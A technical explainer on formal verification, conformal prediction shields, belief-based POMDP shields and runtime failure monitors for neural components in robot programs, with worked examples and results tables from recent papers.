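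They tested the method on a thermostat, two vehicles on a racetrack, an aircraft avoiding a collision and a cart balancing a pole. With 200 training examples, about 80% of the trajectories they checked were provably safe. An extended version of DiffAI, an earlier method, needed thousands of examples to reach that level on the thermostat and failed to produce safe programs for the other three tasks. On the racetrack, the training examples came from a planner that ignored the other vehicle, so the networks could learn to avoid it from the safety loss but not from more data.

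The method samples paths during training, so it can miss a rare unsafe one. Yang and Chaudhuri therefore ran a separate check after training. They divided the starting states into at least 10,000 boxes and used interval arithmetic to follow the program from each. A result of 80% does not prove the whole program safe, but a guard could let it start only from boxes where every trajectory is safe.

### Why proofs stall for cameras

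For `nearest_person`, the output condition is simply an estimate below 1.05 metres. But the input region would be every image that shows a person within 0.55 metres, and nobody can define that set in terms of pixel values.

Researchers usually prove a different property, robustness. In Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, the definition starts from one known image *x̂* and requires that

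‖*x̂* − *x*‖ ≤ ε ⇒ ‖*f*(*x̂*) − *f*(*x*)‖ ≤ δ

for every image *x*. In other words, small changes to the image must cause only small changes in the output. The property matters because changes too small for people to notice can make a network misclassify an image. But it covers only near-copies of one image, and a person who takes a single step changes many pixels by far more than the proof allows. It also doesn't show that the network was right about the original image.

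The benchmarks in the 2026 competition show how small these regions are:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | Ranges of aircraft states |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | Each pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its range |
| MetaRoom, indoor camera | 5,376 | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Camera moves by, for example, 0.01 millimetres |
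| VGGNet-16, image classifier | about 150,000 | 138 million | Changes to anything from one pixel to all of them |

In the main track of the 2025 neural network verification competition, the best verifier, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, either with a proof or with a counterexample. The competing teams vote on which benchmarks enter that track, so this 94% isn't a success rate for networks in general. The largest network in the competition was VGGNet-16, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

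The limit therefore depends on the type of network as well as the number of parameters. The teams that proposed the benchmarks simplified several of the networks. The vision transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. A version of YOLO, a widely used object detector, has a much smaller core than the original and takes images of 52 by 52 pixels.

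Training a network to be easier to verify can also make it less accurate. One network in the 2026 competition, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel, classified 57% of small test images correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove robustness to changes of that size for only 35%.

Adding a second network that generates the images can bring the problem back to a few physical inputs. In a benchmark that appeared in both years, a generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings and draws a vehicle at that distance. Another network then estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as one network with five inputs and checks that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The proof covers only images the generator can draw within the chosen ranges, so if the generator never draws glare or a person in a dark coat, the proof doesn't cover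 them. Perception contracts fitted to sampled images don't need a generator, but they give statistical evidence instead of a proof.

### When a language model rewrites the program

"Proof-carrying code" is code that comes with a proof of its own safety. Komendantskaya proposes extending the idea to programs that call neural networks, so that the code, the specification and all the proofs stay consistent in one environment. Vehicle is a prototype of part of this proposal.

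Verifiers have bugs too, so the proposal also calls for proof certificates, which are records of a proof that a much simpler program can check. Researchers have built a checker for Marabou's certificates and proved it correct. In the 2026 competition, eight of 13 verifiers at least once gave a wrong answer or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN made one such error and the fourth-placed tool made 94. Ladner and colleagues recorded none for the second-placed tool, which its developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

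Vehicle's approach keeps the proof about the program separate from the proof about the network, which limits how much work a rewrite causes. The program proof holds for any network that meets the specification, and the network proof doesn't depend on the rest of the program.

| Change | Proof about the network | Proof about the program |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody retrains the network | Redo | Keep |
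| A language model rewrites the control logic but needs the same specification | Keep | Redo |
| The scaling of the inputs changes | Redo | Keep |
| The program needs a different specification | Redo | Redo |

The last row can apply even when the code barely changes. If the car gets a cheaper sensor with an error of up to 0.3 metres, its readings can reach 3.3 metres, and the limit falls from 1.25 to 3 − 1 − 0.9 = 1.1. The old proof about the network doesn't cover the wider range or the stricter limit.

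If a language model rewrites a program's control logic every day, the proof about the network still holds, but a person or a tool has to redo the proof about the program each time. The program's proof usually takes more work. A verifier can recheck a small network automatically, while people wrote most of the 1,200-line proof for the dosing device. For some simple programs, an SMT solver, which decides whether any values satisfy a logical and arithmetic formula, can redo the program's proof automatically. Engineers can also put the safety-critical logic in a fixed function, like `guarded_drive`, that the language model may call but not edit or bypass. A proof that relies only on that function still holds after any rewrite of the code around it.

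The fixed function should also include the scaling. Suppose the model changes (*x* + 4)/8 to (*x* + 5)/10 in the car's program. A reading of 3.25 metres then becomes 0.825, which represents 2.6 metres under the original scaling. The network file hasn't changed, so its fingerprint still matches, but the theorem no longer applies to the car.

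## What can be guaranteed when perception is sometimes wrong?

Nobody can yet prove that a large neural network that interprets camera images is right about every image, so some guards allow for its errors. The network can return several possible answers when it is unsure, and the guard then permits only actions that are safe for all of them. Engineers can also measure how often the network confuses one situation with another, and the guard can use those rates to calculate how likely each situation is. Both methods give a probability of safety rather than certainty, and both make the robot stop more often.

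### Conformal prediction by hand

Conformal prediction replaces a network's single answer with a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. It works with any network and needs only a calibration set of labelled examples held out from training.

Suppose a network takes an image of the corridor and assigns a probability to each of three zones where the nearest person may be: near (within 1.5 metres), middle (1.5 to 3 metres) or far. Engineers have nine calibration images and accept an error rate α of 20%.

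1. Score each image as 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true zone, so a high score means a bad mistake. In order, the nine scores are 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.65 and 0.90.
2. Find the score with rank ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where *n* is the number of images and the brackets mean rounding up. Here the rank is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.65.
3. For a new image, keep every zone with a score of at most 0.65, which means a probability of at least 0.35.

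If the network gives a new image 0.40 for near, 0.45 for middle and 0.15 for far, the set is {near, middle}. The middle zone scores highest, and there the robot may drive slowly. But the set also includes the near zone, where the robot must stop, so it stops.

The new image also has a score, which makes ten in all. If the ten images are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new image's score is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth. It is therefore among the lowest eight with a probability of 80%, and in that case the set contains the true zone. Exchangeability is a slightly weaker condition than independent draws from one fixed source.

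A smaller error rate needs more data and gives larger sets. At 10%, the rank is nine, the threshold is 0.90 and the new image's set contains all three zones. At 5%, the rank is ten, but there are only nine scores, so every set must contain every zone. At 1%, the sets can't exclude any zone unless there are at least 99 calibration images.

The 80% is also an average over possible calibration sets and over situations. For about one in five sets of nine images, the true rate would be below 70%. And if somebody is near the robot in 5% of images, a network could miss that person every time and still achieve 95% coverage.

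### A shield for a set of possible states

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) builds a shield on these sets. The method starts with an ordinary shield, which assumes the true state is known. For each state *s* and action *a*, software calculates σ(*s*, *a*), the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps after taking *a*, if the controller then acts as safely as possible. The shield allows *a* in *s* if σ(*s*, *a*) is at most a chosen limit λ.

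The conformal shield then allows an action only if the ordinary shield allows it in every state in the network's set. In the taxiing example, an aircraft in the centre and pointing right may turn left or go straight, and one on the right and pointing right must turn left. If the network's set contains both states, the aircraft must turn left. This method needs a model of how the aircraft moves but not of how the taxiway produces an image.

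For the ordinary shield, with perfect perception, Scarbro and colleagues prove a limit on the risk of a whole run. If the controller takes only allowed actions for *n* steps, then

P(an unsafe state within *n* steps) ≤ 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

Each allowed action leads directly to an unsafe state with probability at most λ, so the probability of staying safe for n steps is at least (1 − λ)^n. The probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is therefore at most 1 − (1 − λ)^n. With λ = 0.001, this limit is about 9.5% for 100 steps and 63% for 1,000. It can't be improved in general, because a system whose only action fails with probability λ at every step reaches it exactly. The limit doesn't depend on how far ahead the shield looks, though a longer lookahead can make a particular system safer.

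The theorem assumes that the model of the system's movement is right, that the first state has at least one allowed action, and that the system never gets stuck, meaning it never reaches a state that isn't unsafe but in which the shield allows no action. For example, a shield that checks five steps ahead would let a boat enter a channel where it can't turn round, even if the channel leads to a weir, as long as the weir is more than five steps away. Later, every action would take the boat over the weir within five steps, so the shield would forbid them all. Scarbro and colleagues construct a similar case in which a controller that obeys the shield gets stuck with a probability as close to 1 as they like, so there is no general bound below 1 on the probability of getting stuck.

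Earlier shields avoided this problem by comparing each action with the safest one in the same state, so at least one action always passed. But the safest action may still be very dangerous, so those shields gave no guarantee for a whole run. A stuck state is at least a signal to hand over to a person or a fallback.

A system can also get stuck because the network's prediction is uncertain. If the set of possible states contains both "right, pointing right" and "left, pointing left", no action is safe in both, because they require opposite turns.

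Scarbro and colleagues tested the conformal shield on a simulated wheeled robot that stood in for the aircraft. They took 5,500 images of the taxiway and used 15% of them for calibration. The network had to distinguish 15 states, and each steering command had a 10% chance of turning into a different one. Raising the coverage from 95% to 99% and 99.5% made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far, but more likely to get stuck. At 95% coverage, the robot completed more runs than it did with a shield that relied on the network's single answer. At the two higher levels, it got stuck so often that it generally completed fewer runs than with that simpler shield.

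The theorem doesn't apply to these runs because perception was imperfect. Even with perfect perception, its guarantee would have been weak, because the strictest limit tested, λ = 0.1, allows a failure probability of up to 96% over 30 steps.

### From one observation to a whole run

Conformal prediction limits the probability that the prediction set for one new image misses the true value, but the robot takes 100 images in ten seconds. If each set has a 1% chance of missing it, the chance of at least one miss in those ten seconds can be as high as 100 × 1% = 100%. This sum is the union bound, which holds however the errors are related, but a bound of 100% doesn't rule out any outcome.

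Engineers can limit the chance of any error over 100 images to 5% by making each observation more reliable. Guaranteeing this with the union bound requires an error rate of 0.05% per image, which takes at least 1,999 calibration images. The prediction sets would also be much larger, so the robot would stop more often.

Calibration can also use whole runs. Each calibration run gets the score of its worst image, and a new run's worst score falls below the resulting threshold with the chosen probability, even if errors within a run are closely related. When it does, every set in that run contains the truth. A 95% guarantee needs only 19 calibration runs, but each must be as long as the runs it represents.

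Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, calibrate similarly, with one score per run. They use a latent world model, a network that compresses camera images into an internal state and predicts how this state will change when the robot acts. A robot arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice, and was not supposed to spill any. Before each movement, the world model simulated the next 16 time steps, and a classifier estimated the probability of a spill at each step. If the highest estimate reached a threshold, the arm stopped.

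The camera couldn't show whether the bottle was full. In 50 runs with a full bottle and no guard, the camera-only model estimated the probability of a spill at below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. A threshold of 20% would therefore have let most spills happen. Kim and colleagues used those 50 spills as calibration data, scored each as 1 minus the highest estimate, and accepted an error rate of 12%. The cutoff is the 45th-lowest score, because ⌈51 × 0.88⌉ = 45, so the threshold is the sixth-lowest of the 50 estimates. They did the same for a second model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper's finger.

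| Sensors | Threshold | Full bottle: spills | Empty bottle: needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 2% | 7 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
| Camera and touch | 24% | 7 of 50 | 20 of 50 |

Both models spilled in 14% of runs, close enough to the 12% target that the difference could be due to chance. But calibration couldn't supply the information that the camera-only guard lacked. That guard let the arm pour from a full bottle in 14% of runs and from an empty one in 18%, so it hardly distinguished between them. It kept spills near the target by stopping the arm in most runs.

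Changing a threshold also can't correct a guard that has learned the wrong response, because the threshold determines only when the guard intervenes. In a second task, Kim and colleagues had the arm hold a pan of wax on a hotplate and lift it before the wax passed 72°C. Their guard learned its own fallback inside the world model. When that model was trained only on colour images, which don't show temperature, the guard learned the wrong response: its fallback lifted the pan in 3 of 20 trials and left it on the heat in the others. When the model still received only colour images but was also trained to predict infrared ones, the fallback lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though often earlier than necessary.

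### When the shield changes what the camera sees

In the pouring task, each test ended at the guard's first intervention, so until then the robot behaved exactly as it had in the calibration runs. But a shield that keeps intervening during a run changes where the robot goes, and therefore which images the network receives.

Suppose the network's sets miss the truth in 0.5% of images with nobody near and in 10% of images with somebody near. If somebody is near in 5% of the calibration images, the overall error rate is about 1%, and the calibration is right. Now suppose the shield stops the robot whenever somebody is near, and the robot keeps taking images until the person leaves. If half of its images now show somebody near, the error rate rises to 5.25%. The network and the calibration have not changed, but the new images are no longer exchangeable with the calibration images.

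For this reason, Scarbro and colleagues leave even the guarantee for a single step unproved. They want to show that an action allowed by the conformal shield satisfies σ(*s*, *a*) ≤ λ with probability at least 1 − α. This would follow easily if the calibration images came from runs with the shield, but the shield can't be built until it has been calibrated. They suggest building a first shield, collecting new images while it runs in simulation, recalibrating, and repeating. Each round changes the shield and therefore the images, and they haven't yet examined whether the process converges.

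### A range of error rates for each state

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring errors separately for each true state. In the last example, the rates of 0.5% and 10% stayed the same and only the mix of states changed, so a guard that uses both rates doesn't depend on the mix.

The name refers to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model in which the controller can't see the true state and receives only observations that depend on it. Here the observations are the network's outputs, and each has an interval of possible probabilities instead of a single probability. Before the robot starts, engineers count how often the network returned each possible output for each true state. They then calculate the intervals with the Clopper-Pearson formula, which gives a valid range for any sample size.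 For example, if the network made a particular mistake in 10 of 100 images, the 95% interval runs from about 4.9% to 17.6%. With 100 mistakes in 1,000 images, it narrows to between 8.2% and 12.0%.

All the intervals have to be right at once, so the union bound applies here too. A model with 16 states and 16 outputs has 256 intervals. For 95% confidence in all of them, each can have only about a 0.02% chance of being wrong, so the intervals have to be considerably wider.

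While the robot runs, the shield keeps track of its beliefs. A belief is a list of probabilities, one for each possible true state. Because the error rates are uncertain, many beliefs fit the same history, and the shield carries the whole set forward:

1. After an action, use the model of the robot's movement to update every belief in the set.
2. When the network returns an output, multiply the probability of each state by the probability of that output in that state, for every rate within the interval. Then rescale each belief so that its probabilities add up to 1.
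3. For each action, find the belief in the set under which the action is least likely to be allowed by the ordinary shield. Permit the action only if that probability is at least a threshold β.

Scarbro and Mangal work through a case with two states, which could be a clear corridor and a blocked one. The shield believes that the corridor is clear with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then returns "clear", which it does with a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 when the corridor is clear and 0.2 to 0.4 when it is blocked. The least favourable combination gives

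(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.28 / 0.52 ≈ 0.54,

and the most favourable gives about 0.87. If driving is safe only in a clear corridor, a shield with β = 0.5 lets the robot drive and one with β = 0.6 doesn't.

The exact set of beliefs soon becomes too complicated to calculate because the number of its corners can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The shield therefore stores only the highest and lowest probability of each state, which it finds by linear programming. The resulting set contains every belief that fits the history and some that don't, which can make the shield stricter but never more permissive.

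A run of *H* steps stays safe with a probability of at least (βγ)^*H*, where γ is the lowest probability that an action allowed by the ordinary shield keeps the system in its safe set for one more step. This bound itself holds only with the confidence chosen for the intervals. Even if γ = 1, β = 0.95 gives a bound of only about 36% after 20 steps, and a 95% guarantee over 100 steps would need β to be about 0.9995.

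The guarantee also assumes, as a POMDP does, that the network's errors at successive steps are independent once the true states are fixed. Camera images can easily violate this assumption. Suppose the network returns "clear" for 90% of images of an empty corridor and 10% of images of a blocked one. Starting from even odds, three "clear" outputs in a row raise the belief in an empty corridor to 99.9%. But the network can miss a person in a dark coat in all three images, and the shield then treats one mistake as three independent pieces of evidence. Wider intervals only partly compensate for such correlated errors.

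Like perception contracts fitted to samples, the intervals also don't cover conditions that were missing from the test images.

### What the stricter shields cost

Scarbro and Mangal tested several shields on four simulated tasks. TaxiNet is the earlier taxiing example, with error rates from a real perception network. In Obstacle, a robot must cross a grid without hitting anything. In CartPole, a cart balances a pole. In Refuel, a vehicle must avoid obstacles and not run out of fuel away from a filling station. The error rates in Obstacle and Refuel were invented. A neural controller proposed each action, and if the shield rejected it, the system took a random permitted action instead.

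The table compares the full method with two versions that need less computation. One follows up to 500 sampled beliefs, and the other follows a single belief based on the average error rates. Neither has the full method's guarantee. Each shield uses the threshold β at which it failed least often in 200 runs.

| Failed / stuck | True states | Network outputs | Full set of beliefs | Sampled beliefs | Single belief |
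|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 16 | 16 | 25.5% / 21.5% | 26.5% / 26.5% | 35.5% / 15.5% |
| Obstacle | 50 | 3 | 5.5% / 80.5% | 8.5% / 86% | 16% / 52.5% |
| CartPole | 82 | 82 | Too slow | 0.5% / 0% | 1.5% / 0% |
| Refuel | 344 | 29 | Too slow | 0% / 100% | 0% / 84% |

The full method had the fewest failures of these three wherever it could run, but often by stopping the robot. In Obstacle, it finished only 14% of runs safely, compared with 31.5% for the single belief. The choice of shield hardly mattered in CartPole, because one output from the network usually identified the state. A shield with no memory, which used only the latest output, did badly in TaxiNet, where its lowest failure rate was 8.5%, with 91.5% of runs stuck. But in Refuel, the same shield with a low threshold finished 97% of runs safely and never got stuck, which was better than any shield with a memory.

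The advantage in TaxiNet may be smaller than it appears in the table. Picking the best of nine thresholds using the same runs that produced the reported results favours lucky results. The full method also failed more often at β = 0.95 (34%) than at β = 0.90 (25.5%), although the higher threshold is stricter. In a separate test with different interval widths, the best failure rates under unfavourable error rates were 27% for the full method and 29.5% for the single belief. The single belief got stuck in only 0.5% of those runs.

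An older approach tracks which states are possible but not how likely each one is. In TaxiNet, it blocked 91% of runs because it let even a very unlikely state rule out an action.

Scarbro and Mangal also compared their shields with the conformal one, using the simulated taxiing images from the 2025 study:

| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, 99.5% coverage | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
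| Conformal, 95% coverage | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Full set of beliefs | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Single belief | 47% | 15% | 38% |

At high coverage, the conformal shield prevented failures mostly by blocking the robot. At lower coverage it rarely blocked it, but three quarters of the runs failed. The conformal shield treats every state in the network's set alike and doesn't use earlier images, while the other shields use both the probabilities and the history. The comparison doesn't show how much harm the loss of exchangeability does, because in each state the conformal sets came from the same distribution as the calibration data.

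Even the safest of these shields failed in one run in eight within 20 steps, so none would be acceptable on a real aircraft. They fail partly because the network often can't distinguish states that need opposite corrections. A shield can respond to that uncertainty by stopping, but it can't recover information lost in the image or the network.

The full method is also slow. In TaxiNet, which has only 16 states, a decision took an average of 83.1 milliseconds, compared with 21.2 for sampled beliefs and 0.0094 for a single belief. A robot that checks for people every 100 milliseconds would have little time left for anything else if the full method took that long. In Refuel, which has 344 states, sampling took 384 milliseconds and the full method was infeasible. A real corridor, with continuous positions and several people, would have to be divided into a manageable number of states, which would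 add errors that these guarantees don't cover.

### Passing prediction sets through a program

These shields check actions after the program has chosen them. A generated program also uses network outputs in its own calculations, branches and loops, and engineers can pass prediction sets through those too. Every variable then holds a set of possible values.

*Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that reads four handwritten digits and counts how many are greater than 5. The network returns the sets of possible values {3}, {0, 8}, {6, 9} and {7}. The first digit doesn't count and the fourth does. The third also counts, because 6 and 9 are both greater than 5, so the uncertainty about its value doesn't affect the result. Only the second digit leaves the count in doubt, so the answer is {2, 3}.

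Branches work the same way. If a condition evaluates to {True, False}, the program runs both branches and combines the results. *Quasar* (Mell, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that finds the drinks in a photograph and asks a second network whether each one contains alcohol. The system replaces the loop over the drinks with one copy of its body for each drink. If the answer for any drink is certainly yes, the program returns True, however uncertain the others are. If one answer is {yes, no} and the rest are no, it returns {True, False}.

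If every set contains the truth, the final set contains the answer that the program would give with perfect networks, though that answer may still be wrong if the program's logic is wrong. The chances of a miss add up across calls, so ten calls at 95% coverage each guarantee only 50% coverage for the result. *Confidence Calibration for Systems with Cascaded Predictive Modules* (2023) found that calibrating each module separately was not enough to describe the uncertainty of the whole system. Engineers can divide the permitted error among the calls, giving each of ten calls 1% if the total is 10%. Or they can calibrate the final result by adjusting all the sets together until the program's output contains the right answer often enough on test examples. Such a guarantee is an average over the tasks and programs in the calibration data, so it doesn't apply to each new program that a language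 model writes.

The computation needed to try every combination grows quickly. Five images with four possible digits each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. A faster method, abstract interpretation, replaces each set with a simpler description such as an interval, so {0, 8} becomes every number from 0 to 8. This is safe but less precise. If the program checks whether the digit is between 2 and 7, the interval gives {True, False}, even though 0 and 8 both fail the test. *Uncertainty Quantification for Neurosymbolic Programs via Compositional Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Park and Bastani, 2024) reduces this loss of precision by also applying conformal prediction at points in the middle of the program. This requires having the full program in advance. On programs that processed handwritten digits and everyday photographs, the method kept the sets to a reasonable size and still met its coverage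 guarantee.

Mell and colleagues extend the idea to code written by language models. Python has no simple way to run both branches of a condition, so they have the model write in a restricted subset of Python and translate the result into their own language, Quasar. The restriction lowered accuracy on questions about images only slightly, from 71.8% with unrestricted Python to 71.4%.

A robot's program is harder to run in this way because some of its calls have physical effects. In line 4 of the running example, with a distance of {1.2, 1.8} metres, the condition `d < STOP_DISTANCE` is true for one value and false for the other. The computer can evaluate both branches, but the robot can't both stop and drive on. Quasar separates calculations inside the program from calls that affect the world, and a robot needs a similar separation. The program can follow both branches as far as the first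 motor command on each, and then a guard has to choose a command that is safe in both cases, here `stop()`.

Loops cause a related problem. A program can examine a fixed list of drinks one at a time, but line 2 repeats until the robot is at the shelf. If `at("shelf")` keeps returning {True, False}, one version of the program has moved on to the grasp while another is still driving. Stopping is safe in both versions, but then the robot doesn't fetch the mug. To find out where it is, the robot needs another measurement, such as a second image from a different angle or a sighting of a marker on the shelf.

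## How does a monitor notice that a neural component has failed?

The contract on `nearest_person` assumes that the corridor is lit and that nothing hides the person. Either assumption can become false during a run, when somebody switches off the lights or walks behind a pillar. A light sensor detects the first change directly, and direct measurements like this are preferable wherever they exist. But a light sensor can't detect that a person is hidden or that a network has misread a clear image. For these failures, a monitor needs an indirect signal, which Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues call a surrogate in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*. A surrogate is a quantity that the monitor can calculate without knowing the right answer and that tends to change when the network makes mistakes.

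Much of the recent work concerns vision-language-action policies, which are networks that map images and an instruction directly to motor commands. In the running example, `grasp` could be such a policy.

### Unfamiliar images

One possible signal is an image unlike those in the training data. Comparing pixels is of little use, since a person who takes one step changes many of them. Monitors usually compare features instead, the numbers that a network calculates from the image on the way to its output. A common score is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

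*D*² = (*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*),

where *f* is the list of features for the current image and *μ* is their average over the training data. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together.

Suppose two features, *x* and *y*, each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The formula becomes (*x*² − 1.8*xy* + *y*²)/0.19. An image with features (2, 2) scores 4.2, while one with features (2, −2) scores 80. Both are the same ordinary distance from the average, but the two features nearly always rise and fall together in the training data, so the second image is much more unusual.

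*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) applies this score to policies that plan a short sequence of movements at a time. The network's last layer holds one list of features for each planned movement. The monitor uses a separate average and covariance for each position in the sequence, and takes the largest of the resulting distances. These policies start each plan from random noise, so the features would vary even if the image stayed the same. To prevent this, the monitor always calculates the features from the same noise sample.

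A robot can succeed even when it sees unfamiliar images. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* describes a simulation in which two robots close a box. The policy succeeded in 41% of runs with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. Three monitors that compared image features with those from earlier successful runs raised a false alarm in every one of these successful runs.

The score can also stop indicating failure when the task changes. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing detectors by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes passed. Guessing would give 50%. With one policy, the Mahalanobis distance reached 67.0% on tasks that the detector's data covered and 51.3% on new ones.

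### Plans that disagree

A monitor can also compare the policy's successive plans. If the policy plans ten movements, carries out five and then plans again, the last five movements of the old plan cover the same moments as the first five of the new one. If successive plans keep differing where they overlap, the robot is probably in a situation that the policy can't handle.

The second detector in *VLA-FAIL* measures the average gap between the overlapping parts. It divides the gap by how far the gripper moves during that stretch, because an error of one centimetre matters more in a slow, precise movement than in a fast one. Even a sound policy sometimes changes its plan, so the detector smooths the score by giving each new value a weight of one tenth. If the disagreement jumps to a new level, the smoothed score therefore takes seven plans to make half of that jump. The combined monitor raises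 an alarm when either score exceeds its threshold.

Sentinel, the monitor in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, includes STAC, an earlier detector of the same kind that needs more computation. Some policies can pass an obstacle on either side, so one sampled plan may go left and the next right even when nothing is wrong. STAC therefore samples many plans at each step, measures how much their distribution has changed, and adds up the changes from the start of the run.

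Seligmann and colleagues tested their monitor on six real-robot tasks with two policies, π0.5 and X-VLA, using about 80 runs for each combination. They set each detector's threshold to allow false alarms in 5% of successful runs. For one task, the paper prints identical figures for both policies, perhaps by mistake, so the table omits that task.

| Task | π0.5: failures caught | π0.5: successful runs stopped | X-VLA: failures caught | X-VLA: successful runs stopped |
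|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 82% | 14% | 52% | 0% |
| Drawer | 69% | 33% | 96% | 7% |
| Kitchen | 89% | 12% | 100% | 14% |
| Stack T | 66% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| Mixer | 33% | 0% | 92% | 17% |

The results vary so much partly because only 20 successful runs were available for calibration. At a 5% error rate, the conformal threshold is the highest of the 20 scores, so one odd run can raise it far enough that the monitor misses most failures. Few successful runs were left to measure false alarms. Judging by the paper's other figures, about six remained for Mixer with X-VLA and one for Stack T, so the 17% is probably a single stopped run.

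The Mahalanobis score and the plan comparison catch different failures. On Blocks with π0.5, the Mahalanobis score caught 3% of failures and the plan comparison caught 82%. On Drawer with X-VLA, the Mahalanobis score caught 96% and the plan comparison caught 40%.

A detector that works for one policy may be useless for another. In the simulated box task, the best version of STAC detected 99% of failures and raised no alarm in 94% of successful runs. When Seligmann and colleagues applied STAC to X-VLA, it detected every failure in one task and none in the other five.

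### Lack of progress

A robot that puts a mug in the wrong place, or stops moving with its arm stretched out, still produces steady plans. A monitor can catch such failures by estimating how far the task has advanced and comparing it with the time elapsed.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, found that a weighted sum of a policy's internal activations gives a usable estimate. They trained this sum, called a linear probe, only on successful runs. The label at each moment is the share of the run still to come, which needs no human annotation. During use, the score is

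*s* = *r* − (1 − *t*/*μ*),

where *r* is the probe's estimate of the remaining share, *t* is the time since the start and *μ* is the average length of a successful run. Suppose a successful run takes 20 seconds on average. After 10 seconds, half of the task should remain. If the probe's estimate is 0.8, the robot is behind schedule and the score is 0.3.

This design makes early alarms difficult. The remaining share can't be more than 1, so the score can't go much above *t*/*μ*. After a quarter of the usual time, even a robot that has achieved nothing scores only about 0.25. The results from 600 simulated runs, half of them failures, fit this. With a threshold that stops 5% of successful runs, the monitors had caught these shares of the failures by each point in the run:

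| Share of the run elapsed | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Probes | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE-LSTM, trained on labelled failures | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Robometer, a general progress estimator | 1% | 8% | 21% | 33% |

On average, Progress Probes raised its alarm 60% of the way through a failed run. On a real robot arm, it did best on tasks such as stacking blocks and worst on pouring coffee beans, where it ranked failed and sound moments worse than chance. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spilled beans take up so little of the image that the activations barely change. But each task had only 20 test runs, and versions of the probe trained on other tasks did well on the bean task.

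A separate vision-language model can also judge progress from the camera images, as the visual differencing module in CaP-Agent0 does. Sentinel sends GPT-4o (2024) a video of the run so far, a description of the task and the time limit. In the box task, GPT-4o classified every run as a failure when given only a single image. With video, it correctly classified 91% of the successful runs and 77% of the failed ones.

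Such judges often miss physical details. *FailBench* (2026) reports a manual inspection of their errors, mostly those of the open model Gemma-4-31B-it. The judges usually noticed when a robot handled the wrong object, but they mostly missed grippers that closed on nothing, grasps that slipped and objects released in the wrong place. In one case the model reported that grapes were inside the gripper because they appeared between its jaws from one camera angle, although two other views showed them still on the table. The inspection covered only a small share of the errors and followed no fixed protocol, but it suggests that a sensor measuring the gap between the gripper's fingers would be a better check on `grasp("mug")` than having a judge look at the picture again.

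Sentinel runs STAC and the video judge in parallel. The thesis reports 20 runs in which a real robot had to push a chair under a table, ten successful and ten failed:

| Monitor | Failures caught | Successful runs stopped | Average time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s |
| Video judge | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Both (Sentinel) | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |

Detecting ten out of ten failures gives 95% confidence that the true detection rate is at least about 74%. In simulated tasks where the policy mostly failed without acting erratically, STAC alone caught 44% of failures. The combination caught 93%, but it also raised the share of successful runs that were stopped by 7 percentage points.

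### Conflict between camera and joints

The camera feed itself may be wrong. If it freezes, the policy keeps receiving an old image that looks normal. A repeated image doesn't prove a fault, because the robot may be standing still. But if the joint sensors show that the arm has moved and the image hasn't changed, either the sensors or the camera feed must be wrong.

The monitor in *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the joint angles and recent commands to work out where the gripper should appear in the image, then looks for it there. It also checks the age of each image and whether the expected motion is visible. If the problem looks repairable, for example because the images are a few frames late, the monitor prepares corrected images, lets the policy plan from them and checks the plan before the robot moves. If the feed stays frozen, it stops the arm.

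The test covered 40 simulated tasks with 50 runs each. With a frozen feed, the unprotected policy failed in about 97% of runs. With the monitor, all 2,000 runs ended in a safe stop, on average two small movements after the monitor detected the freeze. Without the stopping rule, the arm made another 259 movements after detection. These counts start at detection, so they don't include the time it took to detect the freeze.

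| Disturbance | Success without monitor | Success with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 93.8% |
| Images three frames late | 76.2% | 86.0% |
| Planned movements drift off course | 83.1% | 90.1% |
| Pattern laid over part of the image | 49.3% | 90.3% |

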